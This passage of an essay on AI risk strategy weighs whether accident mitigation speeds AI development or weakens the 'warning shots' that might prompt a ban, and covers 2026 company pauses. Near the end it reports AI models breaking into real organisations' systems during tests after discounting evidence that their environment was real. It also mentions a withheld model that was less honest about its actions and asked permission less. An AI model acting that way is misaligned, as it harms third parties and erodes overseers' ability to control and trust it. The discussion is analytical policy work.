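The break-even calculations assume that AI gains power at the same pace with mitigation as without it. But companies, investors and governments decide how fast to build, and they may build more powerful AI sooner if mitigation leads them to expect that accidents will be survivable. Mitigation could also soften an accident that would otherwise have shocked them into stopping.

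### Safety as a spur to development

Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary mitigation from their argument, except for measures that "encourage faster development of more powerful AI systems." They promise to say more about these measures but never do so in their discussion of mitigation. They seem to have in mind a mechanism from their earlier reply to the holists, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding, the funding speeds up progress, and the final catastrophe comes sooner.

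A catastrophe can come sooner without being bigger. Suppose again that the harm a failure would do doubles every year, reaching 16 units in year 4. Now suppose mitigation makes AI look safe, which attracts investment, and the harm doubles every nine months instead. If the failure still comes in year 4, it does about 40 units of harm, and mitigation has to remove more than 60% of that to break even. But if the failure comes when AI reaches a particular level of power, it comes in year 3 and does the same 16 units, though the year people lose still matters.

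In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues give a more general reason to expect safety to lead to danger. They think safe AI is not a stable stopping point. Even if engineers built powerful AI systems that were perfectly safe, researchers would go on making them more powerful, and nothing guarantees that the new systems would be safe too. Developers may also find that giving up a little control over a system makes it much more powerful, and Cappelen and colleagues think the temptation to do so could become overwhelming. They say developers have already moved on from safe systems many times, since many existing systems have almost no chance of causing serious harm and developers have still kept building more powerful ones.

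This argument works only if developers would push less hard when AI is dangerous than when it is safe, a comparison the paper does not make. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that they would. It explains why a ban would be so difficult by describing AI development as a race in which each competitor could win vast rewards, bears only part of the risk it creates, and knows that its rivals will carry on if it stops. Competitors in such a race will build more powerful systems with or without mitigation, so mitigation can't add much to the pressure they are already under.

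If the law makes a company pay for the damage its AI does, better hospitals and emergency services reduce the amount it expects to pay, so it may take somewhat more risk. A government could offset this by charging AI companies for part of the cost of emergency services.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, give an example of safety work that may have sped up AI. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people compare two answers from a model, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. Sterri and Skjelbred say this and other alignment techniques were "arguably" crucial in making AI useful enough to succeed commercially. They do not measure the effect, but the claim is plausible, because the technique makes a model more useful as well as better behaved.

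Few mitigation measures lead people to build more dangerous AI. A stock of antivirals doesn't make a chatbot more useful, and containment makes it less useful by cutting it off from the internet. A shutdown switch is less clear, because some customers might buy a powerful system only if they could turn it off. A rough test is whether customers would pay more for an AI system because the measure exists. If they would, the measure probably speeds up development somewhat.

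### Safety as a brake

Concern about safety can also slow development. An early critic of the climbing argument objected that the main safety measure people call for is a pause. In autumn 2026, two leading companies each held something back for safety reasons.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI decided instead to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

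A defender of the climbing argument could count this decision as chalk, a safety measure that lets AI become more powerful before it fails. OpenAI cancelled a release but did not stop development, and its customers went straight to a later model. Whether the decision raised AI's expected power at failure depends on whether the extra safety work slowed OpenAI's progress or only changed which model it released.

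Anthropic's decision looks more like a real pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

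*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the pause as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both could be right, because one company can lose its lead by pausing for six weeks without much changing when some company builds a dangerous system.

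This estimate weakens the pausing objection, because a voluntary pause by one company hardly slows the climb. It also weakens the worry that mitigation will speed the climb up. If a six-week pause in a leading company's largest project changes the date by only 2 or 3 days, a better emergency plan is unlikely to change it by more, unless the plan persuades investors to put more money into the whole industry.

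### The lost warning

The other worry is that people may need a bad accident before they will restrict AI. Cappelen and colleagues consider such accidents, which they call "warning shots", one of the most plausible routes to a ban on AI research that increases capabilities. An accident could convince people that AI is dangerous, and it could help governments coordinate by drawing everyone's attention to the particular capability that caused it.

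They use the "Crucial Scenario" to illustrate how preventing an accident could lead to a worse one. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody acts to halt AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let cities be destroyed. Preventing any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and it avoids the harm the accident would have done.

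Cappelen and colleagues are much less hopeful about accidents in their earlier paper. They consider a holist who expects the first failure with safety measures to be bad enough to end all climbing permanently, and a failure without them to be too mild to do so. They call this view "somewhat naive" but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. If bigger accidents do make better warnings, prevention (the climber's chalk) has an advantage that the climbing argument leaves out, because it leads to a bigger first accident. Mitigation would weaken the warning by making the accident smaller.

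How much this matters depends on a trade-off between an accident's size and its likelihood. Small accidents are likely but will probably not lead to a ban, whereas large ones are more persuasive but less likely to happen at all. The authors give no figures, so the ones below are invented:

| Deaths | Chance of such an accident | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
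| 10,000 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 million | 5% | 60% | 3% |

Suppose mitigation turns the accident that would kill 10,000 people into one that kills 100. It saves about 3,000 lives on average (30% × 9,900), but it reduces the chance of a ban by 5.7 percentage points (30% × 19%). If a ban would save more than about 52,000 lives on average, the mitigation does more harm than good. Even a small chance that a ban would save humanity could put its expected benefit above that threshold.

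But when so much depends on a ban, even a small rise or fall in its likelihood outweighs the lives saved in the accident. Mitigation might make a ban more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that worse accidents build support for a ban only until they become bad enough to cause chaos and panic instead. A safety net that keeps hospitals and governments working after a disaster could leave people better able to agree on a ban and enforce it.

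The number of deaths also seems to be a poor guide to how people react. By Cappelen and colleagues' own account, air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet cars keep getting bigger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant injured nobody, but they say it had a large effect on reactor building in the United States. Mitigation worked in that case, because a containment building kept in most of the radioactive material when the reactor core partly melted. The accident may explain only part of the effect, since orders for new American reactors had already been falling for years, but people clearly noticed it even though nobody died.

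Cappelen and colleagues say that, to be persuasive, an accident must also clearly have been caused by AI and must not seem avoidable through a small change to the system. Neither condition depends on how many people died. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that none of their examples of learning from accidents has shaped a technology for a thousand years, so even a successful ban might save fewer people than its supporters hope.

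### Using accidents without causing them

Cappelen and colleagues want some safety researchers to move from preventing accidents to "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object on ethical and practical grounds.

They object on ethical grounds that the strategy seems to require people to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They doubt this is permissible, and they consider explicit accident leveraging closer to terrorism than their own proposal, which is to use public anger over jobs lost to automation.

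They expect people who profit from AI to describe a small accident as a technical glitch that engineers can fix, and they think a nearly fatal one might come too late for anyone to regain control. They think the biggest problem is that there may be no warning at all, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is powerful enough to win. In that case, mitigating earlier accidents would not deprive anyone of a warning.

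In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they propose putting more effort into turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened, not causing accidents. They also deny that this leveraging means allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes them more likely. Someone allows an accident in that sense if, for example, they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

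This answers the comparison with terrorism, but it doesn't fit everything in the original paper. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say there that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay after an accident over laws that require a licence before release, partly because laws that require payment afterwards are less likely to prevent accidents. People ordinarily expect a regulator to protect them, so a regulator who chose the weaker law for that reason would come close to allowing accidents, as the paper defines "allowing". The regulator's best defence would be that nobody could know which accidents a licence would have prevented.

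The definition is more demanding for mitigation. Once an accident has begun, officials who hold back antivirals or ambulances to make the accident a stronger warning know whom they could help and refuse to help them. Cappelen and colleagues could not consistently defend that. At most, the lost-warning argument is a reason to spend less on preparing for accidents. Even that has a political drawback because, as Sterri and Skjelbred note, people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to use it convincingly in a campaign for safety.

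### Keeping near-accidents visible

The authors' own *AI Survival Stories* offers a better way to keep the warning. It says that a near-accident may be enough for a ban if people learn how close they came to disaster. The Crucial Scenario is such a near-accident, and the warning is lost only because the authors stipulate that nobody responds. If investigators had published what the system tried to do and how many people would have died, governments might have acted in 2030.

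Mitigation therefore needs to reduce the harm without hiding the incident. A shutdown switch that stops an AI system and triggers a public investigation preserves much more of the warning than one that lets the company quietly restart the system. In the invented example, suppose an accident with 100 deaths had a 10% chance of leading to a ban, instead of 1%, because investigators showed it would otherwise have killed 10,000. The downside of mitigation would fall from 5.7 percentage points to 3.

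People who see a near-accident will not always take in the full warning. Some will conclude that the safeguards work and that development can continue, which is the incentive problem again. A convincing investigation would have to explain whether the same safeguard would stop a more powerful system.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI companies disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 that offer a limited test of this idea. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known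 breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). OpenAI's models also broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

None of these incidents came close to a failure in the sense of 10,000 deaths. But AI systems clearly caused them, which meets one of Cappelen and colleagues' conditions for a persuasive accident. The other condition is harder to judge. A mistake in a test setup is a human error that people can blame and then correct. But Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had also been misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

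Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that "a lot of people have grown far more alarmed" as details of the OpenAI case emerged, though this is one commentator's impression.

Proposals for restrictions followed. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to outlaw superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. In a November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development.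 The restrictions that companies adopted, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, were voluntary and much milder than a ban.

The order of events doesn't show that the break-ins led to any of this. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that by 30 July, the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. At most, the episode suggests that incidents far short of a catastrophe can become public, cause alarm and enter a debate about restrictions that is already under way.
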